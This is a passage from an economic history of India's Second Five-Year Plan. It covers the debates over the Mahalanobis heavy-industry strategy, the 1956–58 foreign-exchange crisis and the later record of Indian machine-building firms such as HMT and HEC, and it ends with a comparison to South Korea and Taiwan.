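The ratios were optimistic too. Mahalanobis later put the realised share of capital goods at 36%, slightly above the draft, but output per rupee in that sector at 0.11 instead of 0.20. At those ratios, investment would grow by 4% a year and double in 17 years, not the 10 years implied in 1955. The comparison is rough, since the sectors changed between the draft and the final plan, and a steelworks still under construction produces nothing. Income rose by about 20% over the five years, not 25%. Mahalanobis also reported that the two-sector formula gave an income of Rs 129.7 billion for 1960–61, almost exactly the actual Rs 130.1 billion. This match is weaker support than it appears, because he had used ratios observed over the same five years.

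### Food as capital

C. N. Vakil and P. R. Brahmananda, economists who proposed a rival plan, thought the scarce input was food. They argued that a country with millions of underemployed villagers already has the labour to dig canals and build roads, but first needs food for those workers. They used the term "wage goods" for the goods on which workers spend their wages.

In their scheme, a villager whose work adds nothing to the harvest leaves for a construction site, and the harvest stays the same. If the government can collect the food he used to eat in the village, it can feed him at the site with almost no extra food. They allowed for leaks, because his family might eat some of that food and construction workers might need more than farm hands. Suppose he ate 1 unit of grain in the village and needs 1.1 at the site, and the government recovers 0.7 of the unit he left behind. Each worker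 then needs 0.4 units from elsewhere, so 1,000 extra units of grain support 2,500 workers. Without any recovery, they would support about 909.

The aim was to reach full employment as quickly as possible, which the two-sector model leaves out. The reasoning also reverses Mahalanobis's, because extra food comes first and the labour it supports then produces the machines.

Bhagwati and Chakravarty object that Vakil and Brahmananda's chain of production runs in only one direction, from labour to capital goods to consumer goods. In practice, making capital goods also requires capital goods, so workers with enough to eat still cannot make a turbine without machine tools. Workers also buy cloth and soap, and if the mills are already working at capacity, meeting that demand requires building more of them. Nor had anyone measured how many villagers could leave without reducing the harvest. Vakil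 and Brahmananda's approach suits earthworks, which need many workers and few machines, much better than it suits steel.

Still, the critics had identified an input missing from Mahalanobis's equations. In a college talk published as *Planning in India*, A. D. Shroff (1957), a businessman who had helped draft an earlier plan for India in 1944, said that the government had put heavy industry ahead of food and cloth for a population growing by five million a year. In *Friedman On India*, the American economist Milton Friedman (2000) reports that Mahalanobis showed him household surveys in which the poorest third of Indians ate no more per person at the end of the 1950s than at the beginning. Two decades after Shroff's talk, Vakil (1978) was still pointing out in *Draft Sixth Plan* that the plan-frame had treated agriculture as secondary.

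Their scheme suggests importing food, which would have met part of the need. They did not connect this to food aid, but other economists did so years later.

### Shenoy's dissent

In 1955 the government asked a panel of 21 economists to comment on the plan-frame, and 20 of them supported it. The exception was B. R. Shenoy of Gujarat University. In *A Note of Dissent on the Memorandum of the Panel of Economists*, he accepted the aim of faster growth but argued that India could not save enough to pay for it.

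The planners had first chosen a growth rate and then calculated the investment it required, which was to rise from 6.75% of national income to 10.95% in five years. Shenoy thought this was backward. A government can set its own budget that way because it can take more from the rest of the economy, but a plan covering the whole economy cannot. India's investment had risen from 5.2% of income in 1948–49 to 6.7% in 1951–52, but was still only 6.8% two years later. He considered 8% optimistic for 1961, and thought India could afford to invest Rs 35 to 40 billion rather than the plan's 56 billion.

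The planners proposed to cover part of the gap by deficit financing, which here meant spending newly created money. Shenoy argued that this moves real resources from one user to another without adding any. People hold somewhat more cash as their incomes grow, so the government can safely issue that much. Anything more raises prices. The estimates of the safe amount for five years differed enormously:

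- The plan-frame assumed Rs 10 to 12 billion.
- The other 20 economists accepted up to Rs 10 billion.
- Friedman's estimate was a little under Rs 5 billion.
- Shenoy's was Rs 1.8 to 2.35 billion.

Shenoy's colleagues replied that India had idle workers and idle factories, which new money could bring together. They had evidence of unused capacity in jute, sugar, chemicals and even machine tools. Shenoy answered that they were borrowing a remedy from rich countries, where a recession leaves machines, materials and skilled staff idle at the same time. In India, he said, only unskilled labour was abundant. He suspected that some of the idle plants could not compete with imports at the existing exchange rate.

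The dispute over the figures reflected a disagreement about how far a government could control consumption. In the two-sector model, the machines a country can build determine how much it saves, and Bhagwati and Chakravarty note that this assumes the government can control consumption completely. Shenoy accepted that a communist state could do this but thought a democracy could not, and that a democratic government determined to try would end up with either runaway inflation or fewer liberties.

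Events partly bore Shenoy out. By September 1958, according to a speaker in the Rajya Sabha, deficit financing had already reached Rs 9 billion and inflation was under way. But growth was well above the 12 to 13% that Shenoy had estimated for the First Plan, even after allowing for Friedman's suspicion that the official figures understated inflation. One reason is foreign aid. Shenoy had made an exception for aid far above what the planners expected, and India received it. Friedman put aid during the Second Plan at about 2.5% of national income, or roughly Rs 15 billion, compared with the Rs 4 billion assumed in the plan-frame.

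### Friedman's memorandum

Friedman came to Delhi in the autumn of 1955 as an adviser paid by the American government, which wanted to counter the left-wing economists advising India. In a memorandum that November, he agreed that income could grow by 5% a year but disagreed about how to achieve it.

He first criticized how planners used the capital-output ratio. They treated the link between investment and output as mechanical, he wrote, when it depends on what a country invests in and on the skills of its people. He estimated that physical capital accounted directly for only a fifth of American growth. He argued that if a disaster destroyed the factories of the United States but left the skills, recovery would take a few years, but if it destroyed the skills and left the factories, the loss would be permanent. Mahalanobis's later figures support his claim that the link is not mechanical,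 since a rupee of investment produced 0.38 rupees of yearly output in the Second Plan against 0.51 in the draft. The two-sector model also leaves out skill, because it assumes that anyone can operate a lathe. But skilled workers in a closed economy would still have to rebuild their machine tools first, so the disaster example does not answer Mahalanobis's question.

Friedman also objected that the government was putting money into both extremes, heavy industry and handicrafts, at the expense of small and medium-sized factories. Mahalanobis's table gives capital per job as Rs 20,000 in heavy industry and Rs 2,500 in handicrafts, so some workers would have a great deal of equipment and others very little. Friedman thought that heavy industry should grow out of a broad light industry, though he allowed that steel might be an exception. On a second visit, in 1963, he found an example in the Punjab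 town of Ludhiana, where thousands of small workshops were making bicycles, sewing machines and machine tools. Such workshops could have provided part of the planners' machine-building sector without large state plants, although they do not make rolling mills.

His third complaint was that India fixed the price of the rupee and rationed foreign currency by licence. Friedman wanted a market to set the price. A cheaper rupee would make Indian goods cheaper abroad and imported machines more expensive at home, so firms would export more and use more local equipment without officials telling them to. On this view, a shortage of foreign exchange is a symptom of a general attempt to spend too much. But the remedy fails if foreigners will not buy much more at the lower price.

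Friedman's memorandum stayed out of print for 37 years. Roy (2006), in *Milton Friedman on the Mahalanobis-Nehru "Second Plan"*, later released a franker note that Friedman wrote in February 1956. Friedman gave his harsher verdict after his 1963 visit, but accounts sometimes date it to 1955. The 1991 Project's *Milton Friedman Visits India and Critiques Second Five-Year Plan*, a recent summary, credits him with warning of waste, stagnation and corruption. The memorandum is milder and ends by praising India's good beginning.

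### The payments crisis of 1956–58

The finance minister, C. D. Deshmukh, warned in his 1956 budget speech that even a small shortage of foreign exchange could upset the whole programme. His successor, T. T. Krishnamachari, faced a shortage before the end of the year. In November, in *Speech of Shri T.T. Krishnamachari on Economic Situation and Taxation Proposals*, he told parliament that the central bank's reserves had fallen from Rs 7.46 billion at the end of March to Rs 5.43 billion and were already close to the lowest safe level. At that rate, about Rs 250 million a month, the remainder would have lasted less than two years.

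He attributed the fall in reserves to imports the plan required, not to unplanned buying. Higher prices and items missing from the original budget had raised the plan's cost by Rs 4 to 5 billion. War had closed the Suez Canal, which made shipping scarce and expensive, but most of the fall in reserves came before the closure.

A rough calculation suggests why a policy meant to end dependence on foreign machines began by increasing it. The four-sector model put Rs 18.7 billion into capital goods. If equipment made up 40 to 50% of the cost of a new machinery plant and India had imported all of it, equipping the sector would have cost Rs 7.5 to 9.3 billion over five years, about as much as India's entire reserves at the start. When finished, the sector was to produce Rs 3.7 billion of capital goods a year, enough to recover the foreign exchange spent on equipment in two to two and a half years,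 or about four at the output per rupee that Mahalanobis later reported. Both periods begin only when the plants are working and assume that the plants need no imported parts.

The rest of the plan also raised the import bill. Yearly investment was to grow from about Rs 7.6 billion to Rs 14.8 billion, so equipment imports would have nearly doubled even if no money had moved toward heavy industry. The crisis shows that the planners had not matched a much larger programme to the foreign exchange available. They could have made the same mistake with textile mills, so the crisis is not evidence that investing in machine-building was wrong.

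Krishnamachari responded by tightening import policy and raising duties on luxuries such as wine, watches and motorcycles. He also raised duties on some machinery that Indian firms had begun to make, which protected those firms and made equipment more expensive for everyone else. The drain on reserves continued, and Swarajya's *Over-investment, Over-spending And Deficit Financing* describes them as heavily depleted by the end of the 1957–58 financial year, with payments difficulties persisting from then on. Some members of parliament wanted a pause in planning, but Nehru told the Parliament of India (1957) that he could not imagine "anything more fantastic".

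### Could India have exported more?

The crisis made exports the centre of the argument. The pessimists' case rested on India's main exports, which were tea, jute goods and cotton cloth. People in rich countries do not drink much more tea as their incomes rise. India also supplied so much of the world market's tea and jute that selling more would push down the price. If a 10% cut in price brings 5% more sales, export earnings fall by 5.5%. Other manufactured exports would need an industry that India had not yet built. If all this was true, India could import machines only up to a fixed limit, however much it saved, and it was close to the closed economy of Mahalanobis's equations whether or not it chose to be.

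India's export record seemed to support this view. Export volume over the ten years to 1962 averaged only 3% more than its 1958 level, according to the same Swarajya article.

But exports would also have stayed flat if the government had made exporting unprofitable. The overvalued rupee gave exporters fewer rupees for each pound or dollar they earned, while import controls let them charge high prices at home. In that case, pessimism about exports led to policies that held exports down and so seemed to confirm it. If foreign buyers would have bought 20% more after a 10% price cut, export earnings would have risen by 8%, and Friedman's cheaper rupee would have worked. We can't tell which account is right from total exports alone.

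Bhagwati and Chakravarty conclude that export pessimism, the belief that stagnant world demand would limit India's exports, was close to an after-the-fact justification for the Second Plan's focus on heavy industry, and that it became a serious part of planning only in the Third Plan. The Second Plan did not make this argument, and it treated export earnings so cursorily that Bhagwati and Chakravarty doubt the planners held the belief. Foreign payments had been comfortable under the First Plan.

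This is weak evidence about whether the pessimism was correct, because a reason given late can still be sound. They concede this in their theory. If foreign buyers will take more Indian goods only at steadily lower prices, trade cannot fully replace a domestic machine industry and part of Mahalanobis's case holds, though how much depends on figures the planners never collected.

### How to spend a fixed sum of foreign exchange

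Sen and Raj (1961), in *Alternative Patterns of Growth under Conditions of Stagnant Export Earnings*, gave the sharpest economic statement of export pessimism. If a country earns the same amount abroad every year, it must choose what to import with the money. It has three basic choices, and each leads to a different pattern of growth.

F is the value of the machines the country can import each year, and V is the capital-output ratio in every industry. The calculation leaves out wear for now.

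The country can import looms, meaning any machines that make consumer goods. Each year's imports add F/V to yearly consumption, so consumption grows along a straight line:

C = C0 + F × t ÷ V.

It can instead import machines that make looms but cannot make more of themselves. After t years it has F × t worth of them, and they produce F × t ÷ V of looms a year. The looms accumulate and consumption grows with the square of time:

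C = C0 + F × t² ÷ (2V²).

Or it can import machine tools, which make looms and also make more machine tools. If a share g of all new machines, imported and home-made, goes back into making machines, the consumption formula of the two-sector model applies, with F in place of the initial output of machines:

C = C0 + ((1 − g)/g) × F × (exp(gt/V) − 1).

The country needs no machine industry to start with, because its exports buy the seed.

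With F at 10 units a year, V at 3 and half of all new machines going back into machine-making, consumption rises above its starting level by these amounts:

| Year | Import looms | Import loom-making machines | Import machine tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 17 | 14 | 13 |
| 10 | 33 | 56 | 43 |
| 20 | 67 | 222 | 270 |
| 30 | 100 | 500 | 1,474 |

The loom-making machines overtake the looms after 6 years. Machine tools overtake the looms after 7.5 years but the loom-making machines only after 17, which is more than three five-year plans. Mahalanobis had reasoned in the same direction with an example about fertiliser, and the economist Robert Dorfman noted in *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning* that the example favoured the most indirect method of production. These figures support that method only if a country is prepared to wait.

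Wear considerably strengthens the case for machine tools. If 5% of machines wear out each year, a fixed import of 10 units a year can maintain at most 200 units of looms, which limits the gain in consumption to 67 units. Importing loom-making machines instead raises that limit to 444. The machine-tool path has no such limit, because the sector replaces its own losses and keeps growing at 11.7% a year, doubling every 5.9 years.

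All this requires the country to make all the parts and materials for its machines itself. If imported inputs, such as special steels and bearings, make up 20% of the value of each home-made machine, ten units of foreign exchange can support at most 50 units of new machines a year. Reducing that share to 5% raises the limit to 200 units. Friedman gave cars as an example of how high the share could be. India banned imported cars to save foreign exchange and built copies of foreign models in small numbers, with so many imported components and materials that he thought each vehicle probably cost more foreign exchange than before.

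The result also depends on F staying fixed, and Bhagwati and Chakravarty's doubts about export pessimism apply to this assumption. If exports grew by 10% a year, a country that kept importing only looms would increase its output of consumer goods by 57 units after ten years, 213 after twenty and 636 after thirty. After exporting some of this to pay for the larger imports, it would have 40, 149 and 445 units left for its own people. These amounts are far above the straight line and not much below the path with loom-making machines. The amount in year thirty is still less than a third of what machine tools would give with full closure, but the country would not have to make any lathes to reach it.

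## What India's machine-building industry achieved

India bought more than three-quarters of its machinery abroad when planning began, but by the mid-1970s its own factories supplied about 85%. They made a wide range of machines, though often from foreign designs and at well above world prices. The industry's growth slowed sharply after 1965, when government investment almost stopped growing. Imports grew again after the government lowered trade barriers, and in 2025–26 India imported about 60% of the machine tools it used.

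### Hindustan Machine Tools

India's first substantial machine-tool industry developed during the Second World War. Matthews (1980), in *The Techno-Economic Development of the Indian Machine Tool Industry*, reports that Indian workshops built about 270 machine tools in 1942 and 3,669 in 1945, when few foreign machines could reach the country. Output collapsed after the war as imports returned, and India lost eight important workshops in the partition of the Punjab in 1947. In 1951 the country needed machine tools worth Rs 29.7 million and made less than a sixth of them.

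In 1949 the Indian government decided to build its own machine-tool factory with the Swiss firm Oerlikon. The resulting company, Hindustan Machine Tools (HMT), finished its first five lathes in May 1956, a month after the Second Plan began. The project was close to the option of importing machine tools in Sen and Raj's calculation.

The partners soon disagreed about what to make. Oerlikon wanted to specialize in a single lathe, in batches of 400 a year, while the Indian managers wanted to make at least four kinds of machine. The Swiss view prevailed for a time. Then a new managing director decided to buy out Oerlikon's 10% shareholding and widen the range through agreements with other foreign firms.

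| Year | HMT's machine-tool output | Share of India's output |
|---|---|---|
| 1956 | Rs 3 million | 26% |
| 1961 | Rs 42 million | 55% |
| 1966 | Rs 122 million | 47% |
| 1967 | Rs 93 million | 43% |
| 1971 | Rs 210 million | 57% |
| 1975 | Rs 422 million | 54% |

HMT opened a second plant in Bangalore in 1961 and had three more in other states by 1967. The last of them opened just as Indian industry stopped buying, and HMT's output fell by 24% that year. Its watch factory, set up in 1961 with the Japanese firm Citizen, kept the company viable. HMT's managers decided not to depend on machine tools again. They added printing machinery with an Italian partner, die-casting machines with a Swiss one, tractors with a Czechoslovak one and lamp-making machinery with a Hungarian one. Machine tools fell from all of HMT's output in 1960–61 to 40% in 1977–78.

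The machine tools became more complex. HMT made 2,334 of them in 1969–70 and 2,757 in 1976–77, a rise of 18%, while their total value grew by about 140% after inflation. The company had learned to make difficult machines, but it still got the designs for most new ones from abroad.

### The Heavy Engineering Corporation

In 1958 the planners founded the Heavy Engineering Corporation (HEC) at Ranchi, in eastern India, to build a large part of the production loop in one place. One plant would make heavy castings and forgings, another would turn them into equipment for steelworks, and a third would make the heavy machine tools this work required. HEC was to equip a million tonnes of new steelmaking capacity a year, and the new steelworks could then supply steel for more machines.

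Soviet and British experts gave the government conflicting advice about how large its machine-building plants should be. The Soviet team thought that a plant could not cover its costs if it made less than 45,000 tonnes of equipment a year, and preferred 80,000. The British team proposed smaller plants in different parts of the country, and an Indian committee under Jehangir Ghandy, a director of the Tata company, agreed. The government nevertheless chose the Soviet plan, which came with credit. Czechoslovakia supplied the foundry and the machine-tool plant.

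The government first planned to build 45,000 tonnes of capacity and add the rest later, but in 1960 it decided to build all 80,000 at once. The ministry recorded a further Soviet credit of 1,500 million roubles as the reason, according to *Heavy Engineering Corporation Limited* (1972), a report by the Committee on Public Undertakings, the parliamentary committee that examines state companies. Officials made no new estimate of demand. The ministry replied that the original estimate had already covered 80,000 tonnes.

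Construction ran late because the ground was too weak for ordinary foundations, steel was scarce, and the Soviet suppliers, who were still updating the machinery's design, delivered it late. In 1968, the Committee on Public Undertakings' *Heavy Engineering Corporation Ltd* found that the foundry's main shops had been between 6 and 40% complete on their scheduled completion dates. By 1970–71 all three plants were working, but far below the level HEC's managers had expected.

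| Plant | Full design capacity | Capacity expected by 1970–71 | Output in 1970–71 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foundry and forge | about 138,000 tonnes | 48,990 tonnes | 22,723 tonnes |
| Machine building | 80,000 tonnes | 40,500 tonnes | 21,165 tonnes |
| Heavy machine tools | 278 machines | 56 machines | 18 machines |

The senior official at the ministry told the committee that HEC had used 19 to 20% of its capacity that year. That figure matches the machine-building plant's output of machinery, 15,994 tonnes, which excludes the steel structures that made up the rest of its output. A 1967 forecast had the plant reaching full capacity in 1971–72, but by 1972 the expected date was 1978–79.

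Managers blamed strikes, riots, low productivity and staff who feared making mistakes. The committee put more weight on the plants' dependence on one another. The foundry fell behind, which left the other two plants short of castings, and other Indian foundries could not supply intricate castings of the right quality on time. Freitas and Zachary's distinction between making every part and making enough of every part fits HEC well. On paper the complex had a high degree of closure, but the slowest plant limited the output of all three.

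Orders were short too. In 1970–71 the foundry had orders for 15,120 tonnes, less than a third of its intended capacity. Some of the largest machine tools never carried a workpiece even half as heavy as they could take, because customers wanted smaller equipment than the designers had assumed. In January 1969 the ministry urged the Planning Commission to start the second stage of the Bokaro steelworks immediately to give HEC work, although HEC could not fully supply the equipment Bokaro had already ordered.

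The committee believed that a smaller HEC would have started sooner, cost less and had less idle capacity. But the planners had expected investment to keep growing and had expected to build steelworks continuously for decades. The larger plant, of 80,000 tonnes, might have suited that programme.

### How far imports fell

Despite HEC, Indian factories as a whole took over most of the home market for machinery. Goldar and Renganathan (1990), in *Liberalisation of Capital Goods Imports in India*, give the figures of more than three-quarters imported at the start of planning and about 15% by the mid-1970s. Detailed data begin in 1960, and Mundle and Mukhopadhyay (1991), in *Protection, Growth and Competitiveness*, use them to compare types of equipment. Imports supplied these shares of what India used:

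| Period | Non-electrical machinery | Electrical machinery | Transport equipment | All capital goods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960–63 | 60% | 32% | 17% | 36% |
| 1965–68 | 47% | 20% | 10% | 27% |
| 1970–73 | 26% | 12% | 8% | 17% |
| 1985–88 | 25% | 10% | 8% | 15% |

The overall figure overstates the machine builders' success because it includes trucks, buses and railway wagons. In non-electrical machinery, which includes machine tools, the share stopped falling at about a quarter.

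Machine tools show the same change over a longer period. Matthews's figures give the following totals, in current prices:

| Years | Made in India | Imported | Import share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1951–55 | Rs 26 million | Rs 170 million | 87% |
| 1956–60 | Rs 180 million | Rs 567 million | 76% |
| 1961–65 | Rs 752 million | Rs 1,342 million | 64% |
| 1966–70 | Rs 1,154 million | Rs 1,435 million | 55% |
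| 1971–75 | Rs 2,582 million | Rs 1,105 million | 30% |

India spent more on foreign machine tools in each successive five-year period until the 1970s, even as their share of the market fell. The policy of replacing imports therefore took about fifteen years to reduce the foreign exchange spent on machine tools, although India would have spent more without its own production.

India still imported the machines that were difficult to make. In 1975 imports made up 13% of the machine tools India acquired by number and 30% by value, because the average imported machine cost almost three times as much as the average Indian one. The gap was still wide in 1986–87, when the government raised the customs duty to 110% on 32 kinds of machine tool that Indian firms made and cut it to 55% on 91 kinds that they hardly made.

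Import shares also leave out the imported materials used in Indian machines. In 1987–88 the government lowered the duty on special steel to help machine builders, who could not get enough of it in India. Trade figures for machinery seldom include foreign designs either. A lathe built in Bangalore to a Swiss drawing, with some imported steel, counts as Indian in the statistics.

### The slowdown after 1965

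Mundle and Mukhopadhyay divide the record into three periods and estimate the yearly growth rate in each, after inflation.

| | Mid-1950s to mid-1960s | Mid-1960s to mid-1970s | Mid-1970s to mid-1980s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public investment in fixed capital | 7.1% | 1.3% | 7.9% |
| Private investment in fixed capital | 4.9% | 4.0% | 3.5% |
| Output of non-electrical machinery | 22.5% | 4.7% | 5.8% |
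| Output of all capital goods | 12.7% | 4.5% | 7.4% |

The output rows measure value added (sales minus purchased inputs), and the investment figures in the last column run to 1988–89. Output growth in non-electrical machinery fell by almost four-fifths in the second period and barely recovered afterwards.

Investment by public and private buyers together still grew by 2.8% a year in the second period. The machine builders suffered badly anyway because they are themselves large buyers of machines. Suppose they sell 100 units a year, their sales are growing by 10% and the capital-output ratio is 3. To make 10 more units next year, they need 30 units of new machines for their own factories, so they buy 30% of their own output.

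If investment elsewhere then stays level, the machine builders no longer need extra capacity, and their own orders for 30 units disappear. Sales fall to 70 units, and almost a third of the capacity stands idle. If sales then grow by 10% a year again, the builders don't need to expand for nearly four years. Demand for machines that make machines therefore depends mainly on how fast investment grows, and even a pause in growth can cause a slump.

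Replacing worn-out equipment softens the fall in demand for machines, but owners can postpone replacing it. Matthews notes that Indian workshops commonly used machine tools up to sixty years old. The two-sector model has no such slumps because Fel'dman and Mahalanobis assumed that every factory always runs at full capacity. In India, where the government controlled only part of the economy, nobody had to buy what the machine builders made.

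India's machine-building output fell in 1966, and its machine-tool output fell a year later. Indian firms made 14,931 machine tools in 1966 and 7,879 in 1968. The total value of machine-tool purchases, including imports, dropped by 45% between 1966 and 1969. The government also suspended five-year planning during this period, which made future orders even less certain.

The mechanism explains why a small change in investment hurt machine builders so much, but not why investment slowed. The government seems to have been responsible, since growth in private investment declined only gently. The state owned most steelworks, railways and power stations and so bought much of the heavy equipment. Chandrasekhar and Ghosh, in *Capital Goods Conundrum*, also blame the government's failure to sustain public investment.

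Drought is part of the reason for the slowdown. The monsoon failed in 1965 and again in 1966, and the grain harvest fell by about a fifth. Food became expensive, India had to import large amounts of grain, and the government restrained its spending. Vakil and Brahmananda had seen this weakness in a plan that put machines before food. But the harvest recovered in 1967, while public investment grew slowly for most of another decade, so drought can explain only the start of the slowdown.

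Other economists blame industrial licensing, which required firms to get permission to expand or import, and high protection, which let them survive with high costs. Both hurt efficiency, but they are less convincing as a cause of the break in 1965 because the government had also applied them during the boom. They help explain why Indian firms could not escape the slump by selling abroad. In 1965–68 the capital goods industry exported only about 1% of its output.

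Mundle and Mukhopadhyay add that the industry's success made slower growth unavoidable. Sales of domestically made machines grow when the country buys more machines or when a larger share of them is made at home. In non-electrical machinery, the domestic share rose from 40% in the early 1960s to 74% in the early 1970s, which added about 6 percentage points a year to sales growth. This could not continue for long, because replacing every remaining import would have given sales a one-time increase of only 35%. After that, sales could grow only as fast as the country's investment or its exports.

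This explains the last column of the table better than the other accounts do. Public investment recovered fully after 1975, but non-electrical machinery did not, because domestic production was no longer replacing imports. The estimate of the gain from protection is less certain. Mundle and Mukhopadhyay credit import replacement with the whole difference between the first and third periods, about 17 percentage points of yearly growth in non-electrical machinery. Part of that difference must reflect how small the industry was in 1955, when a single new factory could raise output by several per cent.

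### Why Indian machines cost more

To test whether protection had made the industry competitive, Mundle and Mukhopadhyay compared the domestic selling prices of 18 Indian machines with the pre-duty prices of equivalent imports. They split each difference into three parts: the higher pre-tax cost of materials and components, Indian taxes on those inputs and on the finished machine, and the higher cost of turning materials into a machine, which they attributed to the manufacturers' own inefficiency.

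| Type of machine | Extra cost of materials | Taxes | Extra cost of manufacture | Total above import price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine tools (5 items) | 20% | 51% | 80% | 150% |
| Electrical machinery (4) | 19% | 38% | 1% | 58% |
| Mining machinery (5) | 16% | 35% | 41% | 92% |
| Fertilizer machinery (2) | 36% | 86% | 32% | 154% |
| All 18 items | 19% | 39% | 10% | 68% |

A machine tool that could have been imported for Rs 100 sold for Rs 250 when made in India. This 150% excess comes from a small sample and falls to 111% without one extreme item. Manufacturing accounts for 36 percentage points of the 111. Indian makers of electrical machinery were about as efficient as foreign ones but could not compete because their inputs cost too much.

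Taxes on inputs are especially harmful in a production loop, because a duty on steel and bearings raises the price of a lathe, which raises the cost of the looms it helps to make. But taxes don't use up steel or labour, and the government can spend the money on something else, so the real extra cost for all 18 items is the 29% for materials and manufacture.

In the one-product example with 40% of output reinvested, machines that cost 29% more would lengthen the doubling time from 8.3 years to 13. If India's exports could not have paid for more foreign machines, the cheaper machines were not available, and the comparison overstates what India lost.

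Matthews thinks that India could have made machine tools more cheaply by following Soviet practice of the 1930s. Soviet factories specialized by product, standardized components, made long runs of the same model and left design changes to a central authority. Indian firms instead offered new and improved models, as Western firms did, and the government wanted them to make nearly every type of tool. This conflicted with making tools cheaply, because a wide range of products in a small market means short runs. HMT's managers had faced the same choice between variety and long runs in their argument with Oerlikon.

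The proposal is plausible but hard to test. Matthews admits that the question is conjectural, since the Soviet Union of the 1930s and the India of the 1950s differed in skills, infrastructure and dependence on trade. Long production runs also require many customers who want the same lathe, and after 1966 there were too few customers of any kind. K. N. Raj, who wrote with Sen about the use of scarce foreign exchange, discussed the role of machine tools in Indian and Chinese growth in an essay that Matthews dates to 1967. India ranked eleventh in the world in machine-tool output in 1966 and sixteenth in 1975, behind Brazil, Poland and Spain.

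### Opening the market

The government began to relax import controls on machinery in 1976–77, and in 1985 it added 201 kinds of capital goods to the list that firms could import without an individual licence. The rupee value of capital goods imports doubled within two years, and many economists blamed the new policy.

Goldar and Renganathan found that most of the increase came from the fall in the rupee, which raised the rupee price of every import. After correcting for exchange rates, they put the rise at 46% instead of 107%. They estimated that all freely importable machines, including those newly added to the list, made up only 7 to 10% of capital goods imports. Tariffs had also replaced some of the protection that licences once gave. Duties averaged 21% of the value of imported machinery and transport equipment in 1968–69, 75% in 1984–85 and still about 60% after the 1985 changes.

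The larger change came after the payments crisis of 1991, when the government abolished most import licences for machinery and began to cut tariffs steeply. Business Standard's *Machine Tools Sector Shows 26% Growth* reported that imports of machine tools rose by 99% in 1995–96 and that Indian output had fallen to about 45% of consumption. According to Chandrasekhar and Ghosh, imports supplied 44% of India's capital goods and 82% of its machine tools in 2014–15.

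Chandrasekhar and Ghosh see this as the result of dismantling protection before the industry was ready. They point out that India taxed some components more heavily than finished machines, so a firm could save money by importing a whole boiler or turbine instead of building one. They also cite research spending of only 0.9% of national income. Their account fits the speed of the change after 1991. But the prices that Mundle and Mukhopadhyay collected before the opening show that buyers already had good reason to switch to imports, even after more than thirty years of protection.

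HEC was failing before foreign competition could have ruined it. The Ministry of Heavy Industries' *Heavy Engineering Corporation Limited* records that losses had wiped out the company's net worth by 1992. An official board ordered it to close in 2004, the government rescued it in 2005, and several later rescues failed. The ministry blamed outdated machinery, too many workers, unused capacity and a lack of working capital. HEC used 16% of its capacity in 2018–19 and 1.4% in 2022–23, when it made 665 tonnes of equipment.

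The Lokmat Times (2023) reported that HEC had orders worth about Rs 15 billion, but all three of its large furnaces had gone cold and it could not pay the Rs 40 to 50 million needed to restart them. Sales recovered to Rs 3.4 billion in 2024–25, but the company still lost Rs 2.3 billion, according to the government's Press Information Bureau. Over its life HEC has supplied about 550,000 tonnes of equipment to the steel industry, which its machine-building plant could have made in seven years at its design capacity.

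HMT made half of India's machine-tool output in 1975. HMT Machine Tools, the state company that now runs the original business, had sales of Rs 1.1 billion in 2024–25 and lost Rs 1.6 billion. Its sales were less than 1% of India's machine-tool output.

### India's position in 2025–26

Indian machine building as a whole has kept growing without its two state champions. According to a Press Information Bureau note, the capital goods industry produced Rs 2.05 trillion of goods in 2024–25 and exported Rs 334 billion. Exports were therefore about 16% of output, up from about 1% in the 1960s.

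India's dependence on imported machinery varies greatly by product. Makhana Mornings' *India’s machinery import gap* (2026) reports estimates by an Indian industry confederation and the Boston Consulting Group that imports meet 36% of demand for capital goods overall. The share is about 5% for earthmoving and mining machinery and 60 to 70% for machine tools, textile machinery and plastics machinery.

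Even low import figures can hide a dependence on foreign parts. An official quoted in Business Standard's *Niti Aayog weighs measures to reduce import dependence in capital goods* (2026) distinguished between machines that India buys whole and machines that it builds around critical parts from countries such as China. China had recently restricted exports of tunnel-boring machines, which India needs for its railways and roads. In November 2026, the Indian cabinet approved Rs 110 billion to support the manufacture of heavy construction equipment.

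Business Standard's *Machine tool makers seek ₹3,000 crore fund to cut dependence on imports* (2026) gives the manufacturers' association's figures for machine tools. In 2025–26 Indian firms made Rs 174 billion worth, 19% more than the year before. The country used Rs 364 billion worth and imported Rs 216 billion, or 59% of what it used, and almost a quarter of the imports came from China. The association blames this reliance on imports mainly on a lack of technology. It wants a government-backed fund of Rs 30 billion to buy 25 to 30 advanced technologies from Europe and the United States, and it expects this to cut imports by Rs 80 to 100 billion. At current demand, that would reduce the import share to 32–37%, still slightly above its level in the early 1970s.

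## South Korea and Taiwan: buying machines with a narrow range of exports

South Korea and Taiwan industrialized with imported machines while India was trying to make its own. They paid for the machines by exporting a few simple manufactured goods, such as clothing and plywood, and built up their own machine industries at the same time. Between 1960 and 1989, income per person grew by 6.8% a year in South Korea and 6.2% a year in Taiwan, doubling about every eleven years. Economists still disagree about whether exports caused the investment or the reverse.

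### Paying for machines with cloth

In 1960 South Korea was about as poor as Ghana, and Taiwan had less than half Mexico's income per person. By 1989 both were richer than Mexico. During the 1950s American aid was their main source of foreign exchange and paid for much of what they could not make. By the end of the decade the United States was preparing to reduce that aid, and both governments made exporting easier by replacing several official exchange rates with one, devaluing their currencies and letting exporters import materials duty-free.

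Around 1960 exports came to less than 5% of South Korea's output and just over 10% of Taiwan's, and manufactures made up a quarter or less of those exports. Export growth came from goods that need many workers and little equipment. In South Korea these were mainly clothing, textiles, plywood, wigs and footwear, and in Taiwan textiles and wood products were among the leading exports. Electronics exports came later. According to *Governing the Market* (Wade 1990), Taiwan rose from twenty-eighth to tenth among the world's exporters of manufactures in the two decades after 1965, and South Korea from thirty-third to thirteenth.

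Much of the money went on equipment. South Korea's imports of machinery and vehicles rose from 2–4% of output in the early 1960s to more than 9% in 1968. Total investment was then still below its 1980 level of 30% of output, so foreign equipment made up at least 30% of investment. If construction took half of investment, a common proportion, at least 60% of new equipment came from abroad. This estimate is rough, but it is far above the figure for India, which imported only 27% of the capital goods it used in 1965–68.

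The one-product growth formula can help explain why access to foreign machines mattered so much. Investment in both countries rose from around 10% of output in the late 1950s to 30% in 1980. Assume a capital-output ratio of 2, which is plausible for an economy with little capital, and 5% yearly wear. Investing 10% of output then only replaces what wears out, while investing 30% makes the economy grow by 10% a year and double in 6.9 years. If foreign machines make up 30% of that investment, they cost 9% of output. With exports of only 2% of output and no aid or loans, the same economy could invest at most 6.7% of its output and would shrink.

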